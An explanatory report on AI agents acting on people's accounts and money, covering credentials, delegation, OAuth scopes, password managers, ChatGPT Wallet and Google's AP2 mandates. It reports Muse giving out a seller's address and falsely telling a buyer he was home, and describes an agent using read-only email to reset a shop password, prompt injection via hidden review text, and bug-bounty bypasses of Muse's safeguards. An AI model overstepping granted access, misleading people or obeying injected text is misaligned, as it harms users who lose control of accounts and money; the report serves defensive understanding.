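# AI agents with access to a person's accounts and payment methods: credential reuse, unauthorised account creation and permission controls

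## What does it mean to let an agent act on your accounts?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to decide on actions and then carries them out, such as opening web pages, filling in forms, sending messages and placing orders. To act for someone, it often needs access to their accounts, such as an email inbox, a bank account or a customer account at a shop. Companies designed those accounts for a human owner who types a password and clicks buttons, and most of the systems behind them still treat whoever is signed in as the owner. An agent, however, uses the owner's rights when the owner isn't present, and it works from instructions that leave much unstated. Most of the vocabulary for discussing these problems comes from identity and access management, a field older than AI agents.

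### One order and five parties

Ana is down to her last pair of contact lenses. She tells her agent to reorder them for at most $90 from an online shop where she has an account, a stored card and a prescription on file.

Five parties take part in this small purchase. Ana gives the instruction and the agent carries it out. A company runs the agent, often on another company's model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented thirty agents, nearly all of which depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The shop is the service, a term that here covers any website, app, shop or bank that holds the account. The payment network and the bank that issued Ana's card move the money.

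The $90 limit appears only in Ana's message to the agent. The shop receives an order and an instruction to charge the stored card, and the payment network receives a merchant, an amount and a card number. Neither can detect that $95 is too much unless someone passes the limit on. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) calls current ways of restricting agents one-sided for this reason. A person can write a strict prompt, but the service the agent uses does not receive it, and the restriction holds only as long as the model follows it.

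The instruction also has gaps. A click on "Place order" is an unambiguous act that a shop can record as consent, but "Reorder my lenses" leaves open whether Ana would accept a different pack size, or a lower price that comes with a subscription. The agent has to work out from ordinary language how much authority she meant to give it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, treats this ambiguity as a main reason agents need new forms of authentication and authorisation.

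### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. When Ana signs in to the lens shop herself, she hardly notices the difference, because the shop checks her password once and then lets her do everything the account allows.

Some login systems already separate confirming who a person is from granting permission to act for them. An outside website that offers OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT* receives the person's name, email address and profile picture, but nothing from their conversations or files. The website must request permission separately to read data or take actions.

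South and colleagues argue that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that this human has permitted the action. A correct password for Ana's account establishes none of these things, because it shows only that someone knows the password.

### Credentials

A credential is anything that proves a right of access. An agent might hold any of the following.

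| Credential | What its holder can do | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Sign in and do nearly everything the owner can, often including changing the password | Change the password and sign out all devices |
| Passkey (a cryptographic key, kept on a device or in a password manager, that replaces the password) | Sign in as the owner, without ever sending the secret key to the service | Delete the passkey in the account's settings |
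| Session cookie (data that a browser sends with each request after a login) | Continue in the signed-in account | Sign out at the service, or wait for the session to expire |
| Access token (a string that a service issues so that software can use an account without the password) | Whatever the token's scope, its list of allowed actions, includes | Disconnect the app in the account's settings, or wait for the token to expire |
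| API key (a string that lets a program call a service directly) | Often everything the service offers to programs | Delete the key and create a new one |
| Card number | With the expiry date and security code, attempt purchases at most online shops | Ask the bank to block and replace the card |

Most of these credentials work for whoever has them. NIST, the US standards institute, points out that API keys and bearer tokens (access tokens that need no further proof from the holder) do not prove identity, so any person or program with a copy can use them. A copied session cookie works the same way, and the technology site Notebookcheck notes that it opens an account without the password or second factor. Passkeys are much harder to copy, but the session that a passkey opens usually depends on an ordinary cookie. The lens shop can't tell whether Ana, her agent or a thief is using that cookie.

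Card numbers carry an extra risk with agents because a person can paste one into the conversation and state a budget. South and colleagues advise against this, since the limit then depends on the model behaving reliably and resisting attack. They prefer authorising the agent to buy at particular services that store the card securely and enforce a spending limit. Payment tokens, which are restricted substitutes for card numbers, serve the same aim.

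### Impersonation and delegation

There are two ways for the agent to come before the shop, and the standard definitions are those of Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. OAuth is the system behind the familiar screens that ask whether an app may access an account. Under impersonation, the agent has Ana's rights and is indistinguishable from her. Under delegation, the agent keeps an identity of its own, and everyone involved understands that it is acting for Ana with some of her rights. Suppose the agent buys the lenses for $84. The shop's log might then contain one of these two lines:

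```
Impersonation:  14:02  customer=ana                   order=lenses  total=$84
Delegation:     14:02  customer=ana  actor=ana-agent  order=lenses  total=$84
```

The extra field in the log comes from the access token. A delegation token can identify both the person, as its "subject", and the agent, as its "actor", and the shop's software copies both identities into the log.

The difference matters when something goes wrong. If the total had been $140, the impersonation entry would be evidence against Ana, because it looks exactly like an order she placed herself. The delegation entry would at least point investigators to the agent and the company that runs it. It would not show that $140 was too much unless the permission included the spending limit in a form the shop could check. South acknowledges that better records also create a privacy risk, because an identifier that makes an agent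 traceable at every service also lets others build a profile of the person behind it.

Jones and colleagues allow for impersonation that is limited in scope or time, or to a single use. An agent that has simply signed in with Ana's password has no such limits.

Many agents are hard to identify. Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, six of the thirty agents in their index explicitly imitated an ordinary Chrome browser on a local or home connection. Seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could verify. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, and such a signature identifies the agent without proving what its user has permitted. McGuinness (2026) observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft from April, that existing specifications provide the building blocks but no consistent way to represent who is acting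 for whom.

### The kinds of agent in late 2026

Whether an agent impersonates the user or works by delegation depends largely on how its makers built it. Browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet, operate a website by clicking, typing and moving between pages. They use the page that the shop made for Ana, so they almost inevitably impersonate her, and South considers it nearly impossible to tell their actions from the user's. These products change quickly. OpenAI scheduled its agent browser, Atlas, to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its functions into ChatGPT and Codex, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*.

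Agents connected to apps usually go through a consent screen and receive an access token. ChatGPT's plugin directory includes Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and Salesforce. Token access suits delegation much better, but it exists only where the service has built a connection, so if the lens shop has none, Ana's agent has to go back to using the website.

Always-on personal agents combine the two routes. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* compares OpenAI's dots, Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark, all of which keep working after the user has left. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reported in September that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and can sign in with saved passwords that the model never sees. An agent like this would handle the lens order as one of dozens of tasks and would still be running the following week.

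A person can also host an agent themselves. The best-known example is OpenClaw, which takes instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack and runs on a language model of the owner's choice, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains. By default, it runs commands on its host machine without asking for approval. Its developers say this is intentional and warn that no setup is "perfectly secure". OpenClaw keeps many of its credentials in files on the same machine. If Ana hosted such an agent, she would take on the work a company would otherwise do, including protecting those files.

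### Least privilege and permissions that linger

Least privilege is the principle that a party should have only the access its task requires, for only as long as the task requires it. For Ana's order, the agent needs permission only to read one prescription and place one order, at one shop, for at most $90. A signed-in session at the shop gives the agent far more access. The agent could probably read her order history, change the delivery address and charge the stored card again.

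Tokens can be narrower, but they can still grant more access than a task needs. Jones and colleagues note that a token requested for several services grants every requested scope at each service. If the agent requests a single token to read prescriptions and place orders at the lens shop and Ana's pharmacy, it can do both at both places, which gives it four rights for a job that needs two.

Deciding in advance what access a task requires is harder with an agent than with ordinary software. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), asks the public how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict the actions an agent will need. In Ana's case, the lenses might be out of stock, or the prescription might have expired. If she grants too little access, the agent gets stuck, but providing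 for every contingency means granting a great deal. Asking her each time doesn't fully solve the problem, because South expects people who face a stream of requests to start approving them by reflex. OpenClaw's developers advise starting with the smallest access that works and widening it later, which is sensible but leaves the owner to remember to narrow it again.

Often nobody withdraws the agent's access when the task is over, which leaves a standing permission, a grant that remains valid afterwards. The order takes a few minutes, but the session may last for weeks because the shop set its length for the convenience of human customers, without regard to the agent's task. OpenAI says of its cloud browser, as quoted by Notebookcheck, that a login "will persist for future tasks until it expires". To end it sooner, the user has to sign out of the site and remove the cookies, according to OpenAI's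 *ChatGPT agent* help page. If Ana doesn't do this, an agent she later sends to find a birthday present may still be signed in at the lens shop.

Permission settings can mislead users about whether an agent still has access to their accounts. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes options, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", that determine when ChatGPT must ask before using a connected account. Changing the option does not revoke access that the account's provider has already granted; the user has to disconnect the account to do that.

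Cancelling a token also does not necessarily cancel a new one obtained in exchange for it. An agent might make such an exchange when it hands part of a job to a second agent, and OAuth does not tightly link the two tokens. South regards revocation along such chains as largely unsolved and suggests limiting credentials by number of uses as well as by time. A token for Ana's order could be limited to a single purchase and expire after thirty minutes, even if she forgot about it.

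### Three different failures

Suppose Ana finds a charge she did not want. The agent may have exceeded its permission, for example by spending $120 when she had allowed $90, or by using the card from the lens shop somewhere else. Credential reuse means using a credential for a task, service or person other than the one it was granted for. An agent can also exceed its permission by opening an account nobody asked for.

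An outsider may also have steered the agent. Someone might hide text in a product review that tells any agent reading it to ship the order to a different address. This is called prompt injection, and it works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as the same kind of input. Staufer and colleagues found documented vulnerabilities of this kind in two of the five browser agents in their index. Researchers showed that one of these, Comet, could follow text on a malicious page as if it were a command. In such a case, Ana's permission may have been reasonable, and the agent would have kept to it if it had not read the page.

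The remaining possibility is that the permission was too broad from the start. A user of Meta's Muse let it handle his sales on Facebook Marketplace. ASCII.jp's *ChatGPTが「業務委託先」に？* reports that it negotiated the price down, gave out his address and arranged the handover without his knowledge, until a buyer turned up at his home. Muse was writing under his name, and it told the buyer at the door that he was home when he was out. Gadget Flow's *OpenAI Dots vs. Meta Muse* adds that the seller had tapped "Allow Always" on a prompt, thinking he would still approve each offer, when the button covered every future Marketplace reply. Classifying this as an overly broad permission depends on that detail, which comes from a blog. If he had tapped "Allow One Time" instead, the same messages would have exceeded the agent's permission.

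## How does an agent get into a person's accounts and records?

An agent can reach an account through a browser, a password manager, an access token, or a secret it finds in text. Ana's agent could use any of these at the lens shop. The method determines what the model receives, what the shop can tell about its visitor, and what Ana must do later to end the access.

| Route | What the model receives | What the service can tell | How long access lasts | How to withdraw it |
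|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana signs in and hands over the agent's browser | The account's pages, but not the password if she uses a protected form | A correct login, often from an unfamiliar computer | Until the session expires | Sign out, or clear the cookies in the agent's browser |
| The agent works in Ana's own browser | Any page it opens, at every site where she is signed in | Ana, on her usual device | As long as her own sessions last | Remove the agent's browser extension |
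| A password manager fills in the login | The name of the saved login, often the username, then the account's pages | A correct login | The login for one agent session, the shop's session until it expires | Refuse the next request and sign out of the shop |
| Ana grants a token through OAuth | Whatever data the service returns within the token's scope | Ana's account and the app that holds the token | Often months, because the app can renew the token | Disconnect the app in the service's settings |
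| The agent reads a password or key in a chat, file or memory | The secret itself | A correct login or a valid key | Until someone changes the secret | Change the secret and delete the copies |

### Signing in and handing over the browser

ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on OpenAI's computers and starts without Ana's logins. When the agent reaches the shop's sign-in page, it pauses and shows her a form. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, her username and password go from the form straight to the remote browser, so the model doesn't receive them and ChatGPT doesn't store them. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing. Ana can also inspect the web address and the live page before she types anything.

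This helps, because a model can't repeat or leak a password it never received. But the form doesn't limit what the agent can do once Ana has signed in. The session also stays on a remote machine, where it continues even when her laptop is closed, as Notebookcheck points out.

OpenAI acknowledges that some websites may block the agent's cloud browser even though they work normally in the person's own browser. This gives people a reason to let the agent use the browser they already use.

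### Lending the agent a signed-in browser

OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* directs people to a Chrome extension when a task needs their existing profile, cookies, open tabs or signed-in sessions. With the extension, Ana doesn't type a password. When the agent opens the lens shop's site, Chrome uses her own laptop and home connection to send the cookie that the shop issued to her weeks ago. Because nobody logs in, nothing prompts the shop to ask for a second factor or email her about a new device.

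The same Chrome profile probably also holds sessions for Ana's email and bank. The agent's settings may stop it from visiting those sites, but it can still reach their cookies. Ana could create a second Chrome profile, sign in only to the lens shop there, and run the agent in that profile. This takes a few minutes and removes most of the access the agent doesn't need.

### Letting a password manager fill in the login

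A password manager can log an agent in without showing it the password. MacRumors' *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (2026) describes one such tool, launched in July for Anthropic's agent Claude. It works in the user's own Chrome browser on a Mac.

The Claude app first pairs with the 1Password app, which checks the Claude app's code signature to confirm that it comes from Anthropic. Each new agent session then gets its own cryptographic keys. At the shop's login page, Claude describes the login it wants and may add a reason. 1Password treats this description as untrusted and uses it only to find matching logins and show Ana the request. She can approve it, choose another login or refuse, and she confirms with her fingerprint or face, according to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*.

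1Password fills in a login only on a page whose address matches the one saved with it, which keeps the login from most lookalike sites. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in and submits the form. If the submission fails, 1Password empties the fields before Claude resumes reading.

Reports differ on whether the agent learns the username. 1Password extended the system to Muse, dots and other agents in October, and Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* reported that usernames stay hidden from all of them. But 1Password's own security description of the Claude version lists the username among the things the agent can read, and it is the better evidence for that version.

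The browser extension discards the login when the task ends, when the browser closes or after nine hours, whichever comes first. Anthropic describes this as access that ends with the task. That is true of the password, but the shop's cookie stays in Chrome until it expires or Ana signs out. 1Password says its guarantees do not cover what the agent does in a signed-in session, so they would not cover Claude ordering eight boxes when Ana wanted two.

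The Claude version doesn't support passkeys, so if Ana had replaced her shop password with a passkey, which is safer, she would have to sign in herself. 1Password also warns that sites with a "Sign in with Google" button may not work as intended.

### Granting a token through OAuth

OAuth avoids the login page on the agent's side altogether, provided that the service has built a connection. South calls its consent flow the primary way for people to give agents access to consumer services such as email and financial data. Suppose the lens shop offers one. The grant would go like this:

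1. The agent's software generates a long random string, the verifier, and keeps it to itself. It then sends Ana's browser to the shop's authorisation page with a request:

```
client_id       ana-agent
scope           prescription.read  orders.create
state           k29fQx
code_challenge  (SHA-256 hash of the verifier)
```

2. Ana signs in on the shop's own page. The shop shows a consent screen, which tells her that the agent wants to view her prescriptions and to place orders with her stored card.
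3. She agrees, and the shop sends her browser back to the agent's software with a short-lived code. The `state` value comes back too, so the software can check that the answer belongs to its own request.
4. The software sends the code and the verifier directly to the shop. The shop hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from step 1. A thief who intercepted the code would fail here, because the hash doesn't reveal the verifier. The technique is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). If the values match, the shop issues an access token and usually a refresh token.
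5. The software attaches the access token to each call. When the agent asks for the prescription, the shop checks the token's expiry date and scope and returns the data. An attempt to change the delivery address fails, since neither scope covers it.
6. The access token expires, often after about an hour. The software presents the refresh token and gets a new one without involving Ana.
7. Ana disconnects the agent in her shop account, and the shop stops accepting the refresh token. An access token that is already in circulation may keep working until it expires, if the shop's servers check only its signature and date.

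In a well-built agent, ordinary software holds both tokens and the model receives only the prescription. Ana has given away much less access than she would with a browser session. The token still has no $90 limit, because a plain scope like `orders.create` can't specify an amount. The refresh token also lets the agent order lenses again next month.

OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* asks the person to review the requested services and permissions before granting access. That review depends on the consent screen being accurate. Many agents connect to services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models tools and data. South criticises MCP for letting any software register itself with a server, which produces large numbers of anonymous clients. The name on a consent screen may therefore be one that the software itself supplied. An MCP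 server also often has to sign in to a further service on the agent's behalf, and that step relied on custom solutions when South's paper appeared in October 2025. Ana might not learn how this further connection works even if she reads her consent screen carefully.

### Why "read and send mail" is so broad

Ana can't remember which brand she bought last time, and the agent offers to look for the order confirmation in her Gmail. Google's `gmail.readonly` scope would let it read all her messages and settings. A second scope, `gmail.send`, would let it send email in her name.

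Suppose the mailbox holds 30,000 messages and the task requires reading one of them once. The grant covers every message and attachment, along with everything that arrives until she revokes it. Google offers a narrower scope, `gmail.metadata`, but it shows only headers and labels, and the brand and lens power are in the message text. Gmail's ordinary scopes divide access by type of action, and none of them limits it to messages from the lens shop.

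An agent can find an old order in someone's email without permission to send messages. Meta (2026) lets people choose whether Muse may only read their mail or also send it. The reviewer in Mint's *I tried Meta’s Muse AI agent* chose read-only access so that the agent couldn't write to her contacts. This prevents embarrassing messages, but the agent can still read her whole archive.

Forwarding only the one message would be better. OpenAI says that each dot will soon have its own email address, so Ana could send it the order confirmation without giving it access to her mailbox. She could do much the same today by copying the brand and power into the chat.

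### Secrets in chats, files and memory

People also paste passwords into conversations. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), citing OpenAI's help pages, reports that OpenAI's protections don't cover those passwords or passwords in a document that the agent reads. In both cases the model receives the password as ordinary text and could copy it into a form, a search box or a summary.

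OpenAI says users can't currently view or delete individual dot memories. Dots also share memories with ChatGPT. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing, but Xcelcor notes that this doesn't delete what the dot already has. If Ana has typed her shop password into a chat, she should change the password rather than rely on deleting the message.

An agent can also come across credentials that nobody meant to give it. Ana may have a note called "logins" in her cloud storage, or an old email from her brother with the password to his streaming account. An agent connected to her files or email may be able to read these, even though no consent screen lists them.

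### How dots and Muse sign in

On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers and made signing in easier. OpenAI says a dot can now, with the person's approval, fill in a login from a personal 1Password vault or from ChatGPT's own Password Manager. The release note reproduced in Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026) also lists the password manager on an iPhone or Android phone as a source of logins.

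Ana might have to answer several questions for the lens order. Unless she has changed the default setting, the dot asks whether it may open the shop's website. It then asks whether it may use her saved login. The purchase needs separate approval because, according to OpenAI's help page, permission to visit a site doesn't count as permission to buy there.

The cloud browser keeps its sessions open between tasks, so Xcelcor says the user approves each login, not each visit. Disconnecting 1Password stops the dot from requesting logins from that vault but doesn't close a session that is already open. To close it, Ana has to clear the shop's cookies.

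At the September launch, OpenAI said that a dot without an assignment does background research in connected apps with read-only access and can't control its browser, The Indian Express reported. These limits reduce the exposure between tasks. Xcelcor found no help page that explains how to remove a login from the new password manager, and no list of the websites where dots can sign in.

Muse also has a browser on a remote machine, but it stores the passwords that people type there, whereas OpenAI says that its sign-in form doesn't. Meta puts any credential that a person shares into secure storage on the machine, so that Muse can use it later without the model receiving it. In TechRadar's *I tried Meta's new Muse AI agent*, the agent found a pair of shorts and then asked for the reviewer's Amazon login to buy them. If Ana used Muse for her lenses, signing out of the shop might not be enough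 to end the agent's access, because it could sign in again with the stored password. She would also need to remove the login from Muse or change her password at the shop.

Meta's main additional safeguard is Sentinel, a separate agent on the same machine that must approve everything Muse sends to the internet. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and asks the person if it finds none. A broad policy set earlier could therefore let a later request through without Sentinel asking the person.

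Muse's activity appears to every website as the user's own, according to Meta's engineering post. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* compared that post with Meta's consumer announcement and found this detail only in the engineering post.

Nearly all these descriptions come from the companies that sell the products, and they leave out problems like the flaw Meta disclosed in November. About four months before launch, a researcher got past an authentication check and reached conversations and access tokens on machines that Meta employees used to test Muse. Meta fixed the problem and paid $300,000, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, but didn't disclose what the tokens allowed or whether it revoked them. The model played no part in this, and hiding a password from the model protects against the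 model's mistakes but not against a break-in where the credentials are stored. Claude's arrangement with 1Password keeps the login on Ana's Mac, but 1Password accepts that an attacker who controls the Mac could interfere with it.

### What records reveal

An agent can do harm just by reading a record, and people now give agents access to very personal ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe links to health information, Experian credit reports and bank accounts. The bank link runs through Plaid, a company that passes data between banks and apps. In November OpenAI brought the health feature to dots, which can use people's medical records to remind them about preventive care. MacRumors reported that Claude gained a similar link to bank and card accounts the same month, with read-only access that does not let it move money.

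These sources contain far more than Ana's order requires. Her card statement would give the price and date of her last purchase, but not the brand or the lens power. It would also show payments for rent, to her pharmacy and perhaps to a therapist. A medical record might include the prescription, along with diagnoses unrelated to her eyes. The lens shop already has the prescription on file, so the agent doesn't need to look anywhere else.

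Broad access also makes these agents useful. After Mint's reviewer connected her inbox, Muse found a dentist bill that she had forgotten. A search limited to lens orders would have missed it. TechRadar's reviewer let the agent learn about him from his email, but got back what he called a distorted image of his life. People who want help that depends on broad access have to accept some exposure, but they can decide separately whether to connect each source. ChatGPT's credit-score feature, for instance, works without a bank connection.

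Withdrawing access later stops new reading. It doesn't erase what the agent has already put into its memory or its notes.

### A mailbox opens other accounts

Access to email calls for more caution than access to other records because services use email to let people regain access to their accounts. Suppose Ana has given her agent read-only access to Gmail but has never shared her lens shop password. The agent opens the shop's login page, selects "Forgot password?" and enters her address. The shop emails a reset link, and the agent reads the message, follows the link and sets a new password. The agent now controls an account with a stored card, and the shop has recorded a routine reset.

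The "read-only" label was accurate throughout, because the agent changed nothing in the mailbox. Many shops shorten the process further by emailing a one-time code or sign-in link instead of using a password. A second factor from an authenticator app would usually stop the agent, unless the service also lets people recover that factor by email.

Companies have begun to close this gap. OpenAI says that the person must take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password, as Xcelcor reports. Muse filters one-time passcodes out of the email that the agent reads. A researcher earned $90,000 by showing that specially formatted text could get past the filter. Meta says it has fixed the weakness, according to eWEEK. Such a filter has to recognise codes in whatever format a service uses, and if it blocked only codes, the agent could still read reset links. Ana could protect herself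 more reliably by moving the recovery address for her bank and other important accounts to a second mailbox that no agent can read.

### How banks moved from passwords to tokens

Banks faced a similar problem from around 2000, when budgeting services asked customers for their online banking passwords, signed in as them and copied the figures from the pages, a practice known as screen scraping. The bank could not reliably tell the service from the customer or a thief. The password also let the service move money, although it only needed to read transactions. Customers could revoke a service's access only by changing the password, which cut off every other service as well.

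Banks and data companies gradually replaced this with interfaces built for software. The customer signs in at the bank, chooses accounts and approves access, and the service gets a token. A token for reading transactions can't make a payment, and the customer can cancel it without changing the password.

In the EU, law drove much of the change. The second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since 2018, requires banks to give licensed companies access to payment accounts when the customer consents. Under technical rules that have applied since September 2019, those companies must identify themselves to the bank. In November 2025, the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on rules to replace the directive, which will continue to apply during a long transition period.

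US rules are weaker. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would have required banks to share data through dedicated interfaces and limited companies to the data reasonably necessary for the customer's request. Banks sued, the bureau decided to rewrite the rule, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred it from enforcing the original during the rewrite. That left American customers dependent on contracts between banks and data companies such as Plaid, though a rewritten rule could change this.

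A browser agent that signs in as Ana works much as the budgeting services did, but it protects the password better and works on far more websites. Banks took about two decades to build an alternative to signing in as the customer, under pressure from regulators in Europe and from large data companies in the US. Neither the European directive nor the American rule covers a lens shop, so the shop can decide whether to offer Ana's agent a token.

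## How does an agent pay with a person's money?

Once Ana's agent has put the lenses in the cart, it needs a way to pay the $84. It could type her card number into the checkout or charge the card saved in her shop account. It could also use a payment token, which is a substitute card number that the card network issues. Or it could use a wallet, a service that holds her cards and makes a payment when she approves it.

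| How the agent pays | Who sees the real card number | What limits the charge | Where Ana can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types the card number into the checkout | The shop or its payment processor, and the model too if she pasted the number into a chat | The card's credit limit and the bank's fraud checks | At the bank, by blocking the card, which also stops her other payments |
| Charges the card stored at the shop | Only the shop or its processor, which already has it | The same, plus any limit that the shop applies | In her shop account, by removing the card or cancelling the order before it ships |
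| Pays with a token | The card network and her bank | The token's conditions, such as a single use or an expiry date | At the issuer of the token, without replacing the card |
| Draws on a wallet | The wallet provider, the network and her bank | Her approval of each purchase, or rules she set earlier | In the wallet, by refusing the purchase or removing the card |

Paying for Ana's lens order with the card stored at the shop protects her against someone spending her money elsewhere, since nobody new learns the number. But the card pays for whatever the account orders, so the agent could buy a year's supply for $240 instead of the $84 cart. If her bank offers virtual cards with spending limits, she could get a rough limit by storing one with a $90 ceiling at the shop.

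Tokens and wallets often work together. The wallet determines whether a payment goes ahead, and the token determines what the shop receives.

### One purchase with ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa as partners. It works through dots, the always-on agents described earlier. If Ana used a dot for her lenses, the purchase would go like this:

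1. Ana adds her card once, through a secure form. She never types the number into the chat. Her bank may ask her to verify the card, according to Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card*.
2. The dot finds the lenses, fills the cart and opens the shop's checkout.
3. A prompt shows her the shop, the items, the $84 total and the card.
4. She approves with her face or fingerprint.
5. The card network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date.
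6. The dot pays with the token at the shop's ordinary checkout. The network and her bank evaluate the charge as usual, and the $84 appears on her real card.
7. The approval leaves a record of what she authorised the dot to buy.

The prompt appears after the dot has chosen the items, so Ana can catch mistakes that a spending limit would miss. If the dot had picked daily lenses instead of monthly ones, the price might have looked right, but Ana could have spotted the error by reading the item line.

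A user's approval doesn't guarantee an order, partly because fraud systems may flag a legitimate agent purchase and decline or cancel it, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. OpenAI is working with fraud-prevention and payment companies to reduce such refusals. It advises users to check for the retailer's own confirmation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*.

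Reports conflict on whether Ana could set her $90 limit in the wallet. Business Today lists spending limits among the current controls. Hindustan Times places them in a later release, along with rules for product categories and time periods, and The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* also says OpenAI expects to add them. The later date is more likely because Hindustan Times specifically excludes these controls from the first rollout. For now, Ana has to check the total against her limit herself.

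It is also unclear how strictly the token limits the shop to the approved purchase. Business Today calls it single-use, which would stop the shop from charging it again next month. Help Net Security mentions no limit on the amount. Without one, a shop could charge $89 after Ana approved $84, and she would have to dispute the difference.

### Why OpenAI retired Instant Checkout

ChatGPT Wallet is OpenAI's second attempt at payments. The first, Instant Checkout, appeared in late 2025. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT showed products in answer to a shopping question, and the person could buy some of them without leaving the chat by tapping "Buy" and confirming the delivery and payment details. Instant Checkout used the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a format for passing an order between ChatGPT and a shop, which OpenAI opened to any merchant that wanted to build an integration.

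OpenAI retired the feature in March 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, retailers were reluctant to pay a 4% fee and few people used the feature. The fee on Ana's order would have been $3.36. Fortune (2026) adds that the feature worked only at selected merchants. The small number of orders probably discouraged shops from building an integration and paying the fee, which in turn kept orders low because shoppers had few places to use the feature.

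The wallet avoids much of this. Its tokens go through a shop's existing card checkout, and OpenAI has so far charged no transaction fee. The Next Web also points out that, under the partnership, Visa handles fraud and disputes, which it already does. But the agent has to operate a website made for people. An Instant Checkout order came through a channel the shop had built for such orders, whereas a dot at the lens shop's checkout can look like the automated traffic that shops try to block.

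### What Visa, Mastercard and Stripe offer

Visa and Mastercard both announced agent programmes in spring 2025. According to BGR's *AI Agents Like ChatGPT Will Soon Shop For You*, Mastercard Agent Pay requires an agent to be registered and authenticated by Mastercard before it can buy anything. The agent then pays with a token. The cardholder can set purchase limits and allowed categories, and Mastercard may ask for a biometric check if a purchase looks unfamiliar or suspicious.

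BGR found that Visa's programme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, had similar features but broader partnerships. In June 2026, Visa agreed to connect the programme to OpenAI's agents. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that users would be able to set spending caps, restrict merchants and require approvals, while Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds.

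If the network enforced the spending cap on Ana's order, it could decline a $95 charge even if the agent had misread or forgotten her instruction. The network still couldn't check whether the box contained the right lenses.

Visa is also revising its token framework and the data it captures to prevent problems that arise between the customer and the merchant. Jack Forestell, its chief product and strategy officer, told Fortune about purchases in which nothing was wrong with the customer's intent or the merchant's processing, but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". An agent ordering the wrong lens power would be one example.

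Stripe, a payment processor, has also opened its Link wallet to agents. People already use Link to fill in saved cards at online checkouts. A wallet like this can come from a company other than the agent's maker, whereas ChatGPT Wallet currently runs only inside OpenAI's dots.

### Mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

A spending cap doesn't record what the person wanted to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to record both the limit and the intended purchase, in signed documents called mandates. Google released the first version in 2025 and version 0.2 in April 2026, then gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group known for passkeys (Google, *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's group that is turning AP2 into a standard. Mastercard has also contributed a companion called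 Verifiable Intent. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence of that consent.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. Ana's agent is the shopping agent, and the lens shop is the merchant. A credential provider, such as her wallet, releases the payment token, and the shop's payment processor handles the charge. The fifth is the trusted surface, a screen that shows Ana what she is about to authorise and obtains her consent. No language model may run that screen. The protocol's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker.

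The two kinds of mandate are checkout mandates, which cover what the agent may buy, and payment mandates, which cover how much it may pay. Either kind can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, authorising one specific purchase. The table follows AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

| Mandate | Main contents | Whose signature it needs | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
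| Open checkout mandate | Acceptable items and quantities, allowed shops, the agent's public key | Ana's | The shop |
| Closed checkout mandate | The cart as the shop signed it, and the cart's hash | Ana's if she is present, otherwise the agent's | The shop |
| Open payment mandate | Maximum amount, allowed payees and cards, a reference to the open checkout mandate, the agent's public key | Ana's | The credential provider, the card network if involved, and the payment processor |
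| Closed payment mandate | The cart's hash, the payee, the exact amount, the card | Ana's if she is present, otherwise the agent's | The same three |

"Ana's signature" may be made by the trusted surface with a key from one of her digital credentials, or by the company that runs the agent, with its own key, after she consents. In the second case, a shop has to rely on the company's claim that Ana agreed.

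After the shop signs the finished cart, software computes a hash of the signed cart, and both closed mandates contain that hash. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different string. If someone attached Ana's payment mandate to another cart, the mismatch would show.

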